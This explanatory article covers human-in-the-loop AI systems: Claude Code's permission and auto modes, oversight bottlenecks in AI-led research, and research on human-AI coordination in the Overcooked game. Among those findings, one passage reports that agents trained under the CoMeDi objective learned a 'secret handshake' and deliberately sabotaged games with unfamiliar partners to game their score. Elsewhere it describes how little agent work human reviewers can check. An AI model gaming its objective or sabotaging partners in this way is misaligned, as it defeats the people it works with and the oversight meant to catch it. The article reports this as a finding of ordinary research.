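# AI systems that work with humans in the loop, and why they need models of the people and machines around them

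## What does it mean for an AI system to keep a human in the loop?

A human-in-the-loop AI system needs a person's input, decision or approval at some step of its work. The person may set the goal, do part of the task, approve steps along the way or check the result. Examples include software that writes code for a programmer, robots that share a workbench with a factory worker and programs that flag scans for a radiologist to read. The outcome depends partly on what the person does, so the system needs expectations about what that person wants, knows and will notice. Researchers call whatever holds these expectations a human model, or a partner model when the partner may also be a machine.

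Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make a website's login page faster. In plan mode, which Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the code and writes a plan, but it normally cannot edit the code until the programmer approves. The programmer can accept the plan, rewrite it in a text editor or send it back with a note on what to change. To write the plan, the agent has to guess what the programmer wants. "Faster" could mean the first visit or repeat visits, and the programmer may have an unwritten constraint in mind, such as keeping the page usable on old phones. The agent also has to guess what the programmer knows, since a programmer who cannot follow a terse plan may approve it anyway.

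Once the work starts, Claude Code in Manual mode stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's designers mostly guessed in advance which actions a person would want to decide on. Alternatively, the programmer can let file edits through and review them afterwards as a diff, a line-by-line listing of what changed. A reviewer with ten minutes to spare has time for a 40-line diff but not a 4,000-line one, so choosing how the agent presents its work involves guessing how much attention the reviewer can give it.

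Claude Code also has an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks, among other things, any that go beyond the user's request. This removes most of the approval prompts, but the second model still has to guess what the user meant in order to tell whether an action exceeds the request.

### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

Manual mode is a clear example of a human in the loop, because the work stops until the person answers. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, no person takes part. This three-way division is familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons. Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a human must start the action, can abort it or has no role.

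Auto mode puts the user on the loop. The user can interrupt at any point, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, but the agent does not wait. A programmer who approves a plan and then chooses to continue in auto mode is in the loop for the plan and on the loop for everything after it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar settings. It can ask before running any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave a restricted area of the machine, or never ask.

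In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code by default asked users to approve every file write and shell command. By late November, sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode by default.

Anthropic grades its own research work on a finer scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), compares it to the levels used for self-driving cars. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. That is roughly what "on the loop" means here, though the scale measures who does the work, not whether anyone can stop it in time.

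In machine learning, "human in the loop" can also refer to people who label examples or rate outputs to train a model. Someone who marks tumours on ten thousand scans shapes the resulting model but takes no part when a hospital later uses it, so the model doesn't need to predict what that person will do. A radiologist who reads the scans it flags does take part, and if the radiologist tends to skim those with low scores, that habit affects how useful the model is. Here, "in the loop" refers only to people who take part in the work itself.

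### The goal and its history

Human-in-the-loop systems aim for a good joint result. A program that performs excellently alone can still be a poor partner if it does work the person was about to do or produces output the person cannot check. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines human-AI teaming as collaboration towards shared goals in which both sides coordinate their actions as they go. It also notes that people often struggle to state their own goals, a difficulty that no amount of skill at the task removes.

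In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had logged his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He also wanted people and computers to cooperate on problems that nobody had fully specified beforehand, which the fixed programs of the time did not allow. He expected the partnership to end eventually, but wrote that it might last ten years or five hundred before machines could do such thinking alone.

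Licklider's division of labour leaves open when the machine should act without being told. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft took up that question in "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" (1999), where "mixed-initiative" means that either side may take the next step. His test system, LookOut, read a user's email and offered to enter meetings in the calendar. Its rule was a calculation of expected benefit. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the user wants the action. Let b be the gain from acting when the user does want it, and c the loss from acting when the user does not. Acting beats doing nothing when

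p × b > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c / (b + c).

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act only when p, the probability that the user wants the action, is above 0.9. If it does a tenth as much harm, p need only exceed about 0.09. This is why a coding agent can sensibly read a file unasked but should not delete a database on the same evidence. Horvitz added a third option, asking the user, which is worth the interruption when p is too low to act but too high to do nothing. Every term in the rule depends on the user, so a system that poorly estimates p, or how disruptive an interruption would be for this user at this moment, will annoy people even if it applies the rule correctly.

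Horvitz's calculation covers a single decision. In longer joint work, each side also needs to keep track of the other, and researchers studying teams of people and machines turned this need into requirements for the machine. Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued in "Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player'" (2004) that automation had to meet conditions that good human teammates meet without thinking. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues based the design of such systems on three requirements in "Coactive Design" (2014).

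- Observability: an agent makes its status, intentions and knowledge visible to others. Claude Code's written plan does this for intentions, and a line at the bottom of the screen shows which permission mode is on.
- Predictability: others can rely on the agent's behaviour when they plan their own. A programmer who turns on automatic file edits knows that the permission covers only the working directory and other folders they have added, and can keep unrelated files elsewhere without watching them.
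- Directability: others can direct the agent, and the agent can direct them. A user can interrupt the agent halfway through a task. In the other direction, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) retells a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline and then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

The first two requirements mainly help the person form a correct model of the agent. The agent also needs a correct model of the person, but it has less information to work with because people do not display their intentions as an agent can. Lou and colleagues apply all three levels of an older theory of situation awareness to the AI as well as to the person. In this theory, a team member perceives what is going on, comprehends it, and projects what will happen next, including what teammates will do.

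### The terms needed to describe a partner

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running commands or moving in a game, to reach a goal. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. A person's behaviour can also be described, at least approximately, as a policy. When two partners share a reward, both receive the same score for their joint result, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and any failure is due to poor coordination or a lack of skill.

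Suppose two partners, one of them human, walk towards each other in a corridor. They score one point if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and nothing if they collide. Keeping left is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. The best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest given how that partner actually behaves. If π_H is the person's policy and R is the shared reward, the best response is the policy π that maximises the expected reward E[R | π, π_H]. If the person keeps left 70% of the time, the best response is to always keep left, which scores 0.7 points on average, compared with 0.3 for always keeping right.

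Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy recorded human actions. A perfect clone of this person would also keep left 70% of the time, and as a partner it would score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is worse than the best response. Copying a person and working well with that person are different objectives. The clone is still useful because an agent can practise against it and learn the best response. In that role, the clone is a human model, which is something an AI system uses to predict what a person will do, want, know or approve.

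In self-play, an agent trains by playing with copies of itself, so it needs no human data. Two copies may well settle on keeping right, which earns them the maximum score when they play together but 0.3 when one of them plays with this person.

A human model can be as crude as the 70% figure. Theory of mind is a richer ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. If there is a puddle on the left side of the corridor, someone who has seen it will probably keep right today, while someone who has not will keep left as usual. An agent can distinguish these cases by representing what the person has seen, but not from a record of past walks alone.

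### What a partner model may contain

A partner model may cover the person's goals, knowledge, skill, habits and attention, and the person's beliefs about the agent. The table applies each of these to the login-page job.

| Content | A question the agent's behaviour has to answer | A likely result of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Does "faster" mean the first visit or repeat visits? | The agent speeds up the wrong thing, and every test passes |
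| Knowledge | Does the programmer know that the page relies on an outside sign-in service? | The plan leaves out the fact that would have changed the decision |
| Skill | Can this programmer spot a security flaw in this language? | The agent counts on a check that the person cannot perform |
| Habits | Does the programmer also edit these files by hand? | The two overwrite each other's changes |
| Attention | Will the reviewer read the whole diff or the first screen of it? | A risky line sits where nobody looks |
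| Beliefs about the agent | Does the programmer assume that the agent has already run the tests? | Neither of them runs the tests |

Few systems need all of this. A robot that passes tools across a bench can do much of its work with habits alone. The contents also change at different speeds. Skill changes over months and attention changes from one minute to the next, so a model that was right in the morning can be wrong by the afternoon. The last row differs in kind from the others because the agent has to model the person's own model of the agent, including what the person expects it to do. Most of the rows still apply when the partner is another machine, though the answers may be quite different from those for a person.

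### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI companies now delegate a large share of their own research to agents, and people remain involved in nearly all of it. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Soni (2026) adds in the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. These figures rely partly on Claude's own ratings, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the upward trend.

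OpenAI's figures, published in November, measure how often its agents succeed, not how much of the work they do. In October, the agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, The Rundown AI reports. These were tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Part of the rise may reflect researchers choosing better tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention over the previous six months.

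The agents' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents had a 79% success rate on those checks but a 75% failure rate on complex coding for inference, the running of finished models. A researcher who hands over both kinds of task needs to know which to check closely.

People have limited time for that checking. For more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring of its agents flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Because people can examine so little of the work, much depends on whether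 the system shows them the right things in a form they can judge.

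## Why do agents that work well with copies of themselves fail with people?

Self-play produced several of AI's best-known results, mostly in games where people were the opponents. Programs that had practised against themselves beat human experts at Go and the video game Dota without playing a person in training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that these agents could handle unfamiliar human opponents because the games were competitive. They predicted that the same training would produce poor partners, and built a cooking game to test this.

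### An opponent's mistake and a partner's mistake

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. An agent in such a game can plan for the worst. For each of its own moves a, it works out the reply o that would hurt it most, and then it picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. If R(a, o) is the agent's payoff, this guarantees the agent at least

max_a min_o R(a, o).

If the opponent plays worse than the agent expects, the agent's payoff stays the same or rises. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent picks a move expecting 3 points, because a competent opponent would hold it to 3. The opponent blunders and the agent gets 7. The agent had the wrong model of its opponent but still got more than it expected. It might have won even more by exploiting the opponent's habits, but it did not need to know them to be sure of 3 points. Trained agents only approximate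 this kind of play, so in practice the guarantee is loose.

When both players receive the same payoff, an agent that assumes a perfect partner aims for the best joint outcome. In the matching example, it expects 8 points, but the partner takes the other branch and both players get 1, the worst result in the game.

Now suppose the agent also has a safe option that pays 5 whatever the partner does. The joint option pays 8 if the partner follows and 1 if not. If q is the probability that the partner follows, the joint option pays on average

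8q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 7q,

which is more than 5 only when q is above 4/7, or about 0.57. This is Horvitz's rule for when to act, with a gain of 3 (8 instead of 5) set against a loss of 4 (1 instead of 5). An agent that assumes an optimal partner sets q to 1 and always takes the joint option. With a partner who follows 40% of the time, it averages 3.8 points and would have done better with the safe 5.

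An agent that plans for the worst sets q to 0 and always takes the safe 5. With a partner who follows 90% of the time, it gives up 2.3 points a round. To choose well, the agent only needs to know whether this particular partner follows more or less than 4/7 of the time, so even a crude human model can be worth having.

A self-play agent trains with a copy that reliably follows, so it learns what to do when q is close to 1 but gets no practice at judging q. A person with a low q may still be competent, like the walker in the corridor who usually keeps left when the agent keeps right. Carroll and colleagues describe an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give hints about the cards others hold. Agents that had trained together used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no human partner would guess.

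More self-play does not necessarily fix this, and *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason. In a zero-sum game, each copy earns reward by exploiting weaknesses in the other's play, so training keeps producing new situations. In a cooperative game, once two copies have found a strategy that works, neither gains by changing alone, and they stop exploring. The agent then has little experience of any other way to do the job when it first works with a person.

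### The Overcooked test

Some evidence already pointed the other way, as mixed teams of people and AI agents had done well at Dota and at a capture-the-flag game. Carroll and colleagues suspected that those teams had succeeded because of the agents' individual skill, so they wanted a game in which skill alone would not be enough. They wrote a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. At every step, each chef moves in one of four directions, stays put or interacts with whatever is in front of it. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, and a game lasts 400 steps.

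The five kitchens make different demands:

- Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily bump into each other.
- Asymmetric Advantages places one chef better for loading onions and the other better for delivering soup, so each should do the work that suits its position.
- Coordination Ring is a narrow loop. Chefs who go round it in opposite directions block each other.
- Forced Coordination gives neither chef access to everything, so neither can serve a soup alone.
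- Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter. Passing onions across the counter is quicker than carrying them round, but new players may not see this.

Carroll and colleagues built their human models from recordings of pairs of people playing together, with about 16 usable games per kitchen. They split the games in half and trained a behaviour-cloned model on each half. The agents could use one clone, the training model, during training. The other, the proxy, stood in for an unfamiliar person at test time. The table lists the agents they compared.

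| Agent | How it works | The partner it is prepared for |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Learns by playing with a copy of itself | Itself |
| Population-based training | Learns in a group of three, where altered copies of the best agent periodically replace the worst | The other agents in its group |
| Joint planner | Computes a near-optimal plan for both chefs, takes one step, then plans again after seeing the partner's move | A partner who follows the best joint plan |
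| Imitation | Acts as the training model would | Nobody in particular |
| Human-aware learner | Learns by playing with the training model | The cloned person |
| Human-aware planner | Plans its own best moves given what the training model would do | The cloned person |

In most kitchens, the human-aware learner started with self-play and gradually switched to training with the human model. When it trained with a competent human model from the start, it tended to let the model do the cooking.

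The self-play and population-trained agents scored very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy they struggled even to match the imitation agent, which had never been trained to work with a partner. The human-aware learner did clearly better than either of them.

Part of this drop was unavoidable, because the proxy was a weaker cook than a fully trained agent. To measure that part, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the proxy as its partner, as a "gold standard" for how well any agent could do with that partner. This agent scored lower than the self-play agents did with their own copies, but much higher than they did with the proxy, so the proxy's limited skill explains only part of the drop.

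Planning took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two kitchens. The joint planner beat the self-play learner when each worked with a copy of itself, but the planner scored far below the gold standard when it worked with the proxy. Much of the loss seemed to come from timing, because its plans relied on a partner who wasted no steps, and people play much more slowly.

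They then recruited 60 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five kitchens with just one of three agents: the self-play agent, the population-trained agent or the human-aware learner. An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than chance would produce, showed that the type of agent affected the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The human-aware learner did significantly better than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It was ahead in three of the five kitchens and roughly level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some cases, a person working with it outscored a pair of people.

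### How the agents failed

Carroll and colleagues describe what they saw in the games, but call their interpretation speculative. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only the top of the two pots. People used both, so the agent waited for soup from the top pot while its partner filled the bottom one.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents usually expected traffic to flow in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the task. People had no such preference. When the two met head-on, the agent kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. The human-aware learner was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

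The habits could be very small. In Cramped Room, the self-play and population-trained agents always delivered a soup by moving right and then down, even when a person was standing in the way and going down first would have worked just as well.

A self-play agent has no explicit human model, but it behaves as if its partner will act as it would, so its own policy is in effect its model of the partner. Carroll and colleagues also used each agent's policy to predict what the people in the study would do next. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted badly, while the cloned models did reasonably well.

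### How well the evidence holds up

The study with people was small, and Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games before the main analysis. Some were broken or incomplete. In others, the person made little attempt to cook and mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games put back, the human-aware learner's lead over the population-trained agent held, but its lead over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = .06). A deployed system will also meet uncooperative people, so the weaker result may be closer to what would happen in use.

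NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), published the reviewers' comments on the submitted version. One reviewer points out that the error bars were clearly apart in only two of the kitchens. Another notes that players seemed to meet the kitchens in a fixed order, so they may have been learning as they went. That would make comparisons between kitchens less reliable, but it would affect comparisons between agents less, since everybody followed the same order. The same reviewer objects that researchers in human-robot interaction had long known not to treat people as optimal. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that work, and they added a test of the idea on agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, where self-play had been so successful.

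The human-aware learner's advantage was also smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted. In Cramped Room, for instance, they learned to keep out of the agent's way. The proxy could not adapt, so the simulation probably overstated the harm that a rigid agent causes. The training model also matched real people less well than it matched the proxy, since the training model and the proxy were cloned from the same pool of recorded games. The comparison is also inexact, because Carroll and colleagues later improved the agents' training settings and reran only the simulations.

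The planner's performance depended heavily on the accuracy of its human model. It did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but badly when it planned around the training model and then had to work with the proxy, even though both clones had learned from the same kind of data. Both chefs in these tests chose their actions without randomness, so once they got in each other's way, they could repeat the same moves until the game ended. These loops are partly due to the lack of randomness, but they also show that an agent can fail by relying fully on a human model that is only slightly wrong.

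### Did the agent learn about people, or just get more practice?

Carroll and colleagues raised a rival explanation. A cloned person behaves more erratically than a self-play copy, so an agent that trains with one sees a wider range of situations. Any noisy partner might therefore have made the agent more robust, whether or not it resembled a human. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population-based training should also make agents more robust, but it did not help. The joint planner also did badly, even though planners can cope with any situation by working out a fresh plan each time. The first reason is fairly weak, because a group of three similar agents offers little variety. Carroll and colleagues accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they wanted to see what would happen if a single agent learned to play in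 arbitrary kitchens.

Some of the same researchers followed this up in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) with a set of small tests, each with an obvious right answer. In one, a plate the agent needs is already on a counter. In another, the partner has stopped moving and the agent has to take over. None of the agents they trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%, although all of them had practised with models that imitate people. A hand-written planning agent scored 86% on tests of unusual situations and 95% on tests of unusual partners. So practising with human models had not made the trained agents robust in general.

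Knott and colleagues also tried starting practice games from situations taken from human play. The agents did better on the robustness tests, but their average score with a varied set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell. This is some evidence against the rival explanation, which is right only if greater robustness leads to higher scores.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested the rival explanation more directly in *OvercookedV2*, using AI partners instead of people. They trained ten self-play agents independently in each of the original kitchens, then paired them with one another. In a second version, the practice games started from situations that had arisen when these different agents played together. Each agent still trained only with its own copy, so no two agents could agree on a convention. The table gives the average scores.

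| Kitchen | Standard self-play: with own copy | Standard self-play: with other agents | Varied starts: with own copy | Varied starts: with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

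Self-play agents had trouble with each other in three kitchens. Varied starts more than doubled the score in two of them and nearly closed the gap in the third. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in the original game come mostly from unfamiliar situations and rarely from a real clash of conventions. Coordination Ring fits that conclusion least well. The gap there shrank only from 118 points to 71, as expected in a kitchen where the chefs have to agree on a direction.

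The top two rows also show why AI partners are an imperfect substitute for people. Independently trained agents worked together almost perfectly in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, but Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents frustrate their human partners in both kitchens. If ten agents pick up the same habit, pairing them with each other will not expose it. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents from the 2019 study and found that even in Cramped Room, a person who left plates on several counters could get them stuck. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again. The human-aware agents had similar trouble.

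Jha and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one Carroll and colleagues had wanted. They trained a self-play agent across a huge range of computer-generated kitchens, then paired it with 80 people in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, neither of which it had seen before. It scored higher than self-play and population-trained agents that had practised in those kitchens. It scored lower than the best existing method, which had also trained in them, but people rated it the better partner and collided with it less. So an agent can learn to work with people reasonably well without any human data, and the rival explanation was at least partly right. The 2019 claim still holds in a narrower form, that practising with a copy of oneself in a single setting is poor preparation for a human partner.

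Training in varied kitchens does not remove conventions altogether. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, looked at a group of self-play agents that had each trained across many kitchens. At one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise, the same difference Carroll and colleagues had seen seven years earlier. Zhang and colleagues then trained a new agent with the whole group as partners and had it predict what would happen next in the game. Playing with 73 people in the same two kitchens that Jha and colleagues used, it outscored all five other methods tested. It also predicted its human partners' movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate in games that went well, though this may be partly because skilled players are easier to predict.

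### When the partner knows something the agent does not

In the original game, both chefs can see everything, so an agent that can handle any situation seldom needs to work out why its partner did something. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which each chef sees only its immediate surroundings and sometimes only one of them can see which recipe to cook. Self-play agents developed private signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. In one of the simpler kitchens, they averaged 154 points with their own copies and −55 with other agents, since wrong deliveries lose points. Training from varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −17, because wider experience of the kitchen doesn't much help an agent that cannot tell what its partner's signal means.

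Language models that write code have since done far better in these kitchens. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 up to two hours to write a program that plays the game. The models could test their drafts only in self-play, but they were told to write a program that would cooperate with independently written ones. In the kitchen just described, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 138 points with their own copies and 137 with programs from separate runs.

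Chirra and colleagues then told the models to maximise the self-play score instead, and kept whichever program scored highest. The more capable models wrote programs that did better with their own copies, but the gap between that score and their score with unfamiliar partners grew wider, so greater ability did not make self-play safe to rely on. When the goal was to work with unfamiliar partners, the more capable models did better at that too. However, all the partners in these kitchens were programs, and models that have learned from much of the same text may agree on a convention more easily with each other than with a person.

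## Must an agent learn from human data, or are varied training partners enough?

Carroll and colleagues got better partners by recording people at play, training models to imitate them and letting agents practise with those models. Each new task needs new recordings, which are expensive and may raise privacy concerns. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that agents could do without them. They agreed that self-play makes agents rigid, but blamed the lack of variety among training partners. They argued that an agent that had practised with enough different artificial partners would also be able to adapt to a person.

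### Fictitious Co-Play

Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values of each neural network.
2. Keep three saved copies of each agent: the untrained network, a half-trained one that scores about half as well as the finished agent, and the finished agent itself.
3. Freeze all 96 copies so that they stop learning.
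4. Train a new agent by pairing it, game after game, with partners picked at random from this pool.

The new agent learns a best response to the pool as a whole. If P is the pool and R is the shared reward, the agent is trained to find the policy π that maximises the average of E[R | π, π_P] over all partners π_P in P. The 2019 approach replaces P with a single model cloned from human behaviour.

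Different seeds lead to different conventions because chance decides between equally good solutions. In the corridor, two copies of an agent that happen to keep left in an early game both earn a point, so they keep left more often until they always do. In another run, they may happen to keep right first and settle on that instead. Copies saved partway through training add differences in skill, since a half-trained agent can do part of the job but wastes many steps. Saving them requires no extra training, because every agent passes through these stages anyway.

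When a whole group learns together, its members tend to end up playing the same way. Freezing the partners stops them from adjusting to the new agent, so the new agent has to do all the adapting. Because its network has a memory of the game so far, it can learn to go clockwise with one partner and anticlockwise with another.

Strouse and colleagues used the five Overcooked kitchens from the 2019 study, with tomatoes in place of onions. They trained agents with several versions of the partner pool to find out which kind of variety mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner.

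| Training pool | With a cloned person | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels (the standard method) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Three skill levels, several network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Finished agents only, several network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An agent trained without the less skilled copies delivered fewer than half as many soups with the cloned person. The number of self-play runs mattered less. With only four runs, which give 12 partners, the agent delivered 8.4 soups, compared with 4.7 when it trained with 32 finished agents. Using more than 32 runs added little. In these kitchens, training with weak partners seems to have helped more than training with partners who followed many different conventions.

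### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens, and after every second game reported which of the last two partners they preferred. The agents had been trained by Fictitious Co-Play, by self-play, in a population of 32 that learned together, or by practice with a model that imitated human play. Because everyone played with every type of agent, differences in skill between participants were less likely to distort the comparison than in the 2019 study, where each person had played with only one type.

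People delivered the most soups when they played with a Fictitious Co-Play agent. The t values, which divide the gap between two averages by the uncertainty in that gap, were 7.8 against agents that had practised with a cloned person, 8.2 against population-trained agents and 12.3 against self-play agents (all p < .001). The Fictitious Co-Play agents did at least as well as the others in every kitchen.

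The preferences were less clear-cut. People liked the Fictitious Co-Play agents best, but their lead over the agents trained with a cloned person was barely significant (p = .047). People also preferred the clone-trained agents to the population-trained ones (p = .003), although both types delivered about as many soups, so the score evidently doesn't measure everything people value in a partner.

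The participants moved rarely, and agents trained by self-play had never met a partner who stood still. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained with partners who stood still, and they moved more than the other agents in all but one kitchen. They also used the two pots slightly more evenly than people did, while all the other types of agent strongly favoured one pot.

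### How good was the human model?

The human model in this comparison was trained on little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and trained the practice partner on half of that data, whereas Carroll and colleagues had about 16 usable games per kitchen. Human data also played a small part in the new method. Strouse and colleagues chose to use 32 self-play runs after checking how well the agents played with a model trained to imitate people, though the new method's agents never learned from such a model.

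Two of the researchers behind the 2019 study soon replied with a colleague. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) argued that agents need human data in tasks where the details of people's mistakes matter. The three set out to build better human models from the same few recordings. Behaviour cloning usually starts from a network with random values, which amounts to assuming that people act at random, so the clone needs much of the data just to learn how to cook. Yang and colleagues started instead from a self-play agent that had learned to cook in many kitchens, and used the recordings to make it play more like a person.

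Agents that practised with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents, so training with a poor human model can be worse than training with none. Agents that practised with the improved clones did best. However, Yang and colleagues tested all of these agents with simulated people, which is weaker evidence than a test with 114 real people.

### Searching for different partners

Random seeds leave the variety of the pool to chance. If a convention emerges in only 2% of self-play runs, the probability that none of 32 runs produces it is 0.98³², or about 52%. Runs can also differ in ways that don't affect a partner, such as which of two free routes a chef takes to the pot.

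Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, replaced chance with a search, which they named CoMeDi. It relies on cross-play, the score that two agents earn together after training apart. The search adds one agent at a time. Let J(π, π′) be the average score of a pair, π* the earlier agent that works best with the new one, and α a weight. The new agent's policy π should maximise

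J(π, π) − α J(π, π*).

An agent that merely takes another route still works well with the earlier agents, so it gains nothing from the difference.

This objective has a loophole. An agent can learn a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place at the start. If its partner picks up the plate, the agent cooks normally, and if not, it sabotages the game. It then scores well with its copy and badly with everyone else without having found a new way to cook. Sarkar and colleagues closed the loophole by starting some practice games with a mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play, then switching to self-play at a random moment without notice. The agent can then no longer infer from a failed handshake that sabotage will raise its score. In a simple test game played on a beam, a player ended the game by stepping off the beam in 16% of cross-play games before this fix, and in none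 once they had tuned it.

They then trained one agent on the whole set of eight conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It averaged 3.68, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The test did not include a Fictitious Co-Play agent. Twenty of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, the one that ordinary self-play had found, and three of the eight conventions almost never matched what anyone did. Yet nobody kept to a single convention throughout. The self-play agent had learned the most popular convention and still did badly, so the new agent's gain probably came largely from coping when people departed from it.

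A search still yields a fixed set of partners. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a generative model of partners, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a way of playing. Changing the numbers produces new partners, including blends of those in the training data. That data can come from simulated agents, people or both, so the method does not belong wholly to either side of the dispute.

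Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, used such a model, trained on simulated agents, to find partners that the learning agent handled badly. In their method, called GOAT, a second network (the adversary) picks the numbers. The adversary is rewarded for regret, which is the score a partner gets with its own copy minus the score it gets with the learning agent. If it were rewarded only for lowering the team's score, it would pick hopeless partners, such as one that stands in a corner. A partner that scores 0 with everyone has a regret of 0, while one that scores 200 with its copy and 60 with the agent has a regret of 140 and is worth practising with. The generative model stays frozen, so the adversary can choose partners but cannot train them to sabotage the game.

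Forty people played with GOAT and five earlier types of agent. In a kitchen where the chefs could make either onion or tomato soup, teams with GOAT scored 38% higher than teams with the best earlier method. In the simpler Counter Circuit, the scores for GOAT and the method of Liang and colleagues did not differ significantly, perhaps because both were close to the maximum.

### Changing the kitchen instead

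All these methods prepare an agent for new partners in one kitchen, but the agent may still fail in a different kitchen. Jha and colleagues illustrated this problem with a small grid game in which two agents score when they stand on different green squares. A self-play agent learns to go to a particular square, while a Fictitious Co-Play agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free. But the Fictitious Co-Play agent failed when the researchers moved the squares and the starting positions.

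They then trained agents in self-play with new positions in every game. On the original layout, which they had never seen, the agents achieved a normalised score of 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, close to an ideal agent's 0.955. Jha and colleagues used the same approach for the Overcooked agent that people had rated highly, with a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens.

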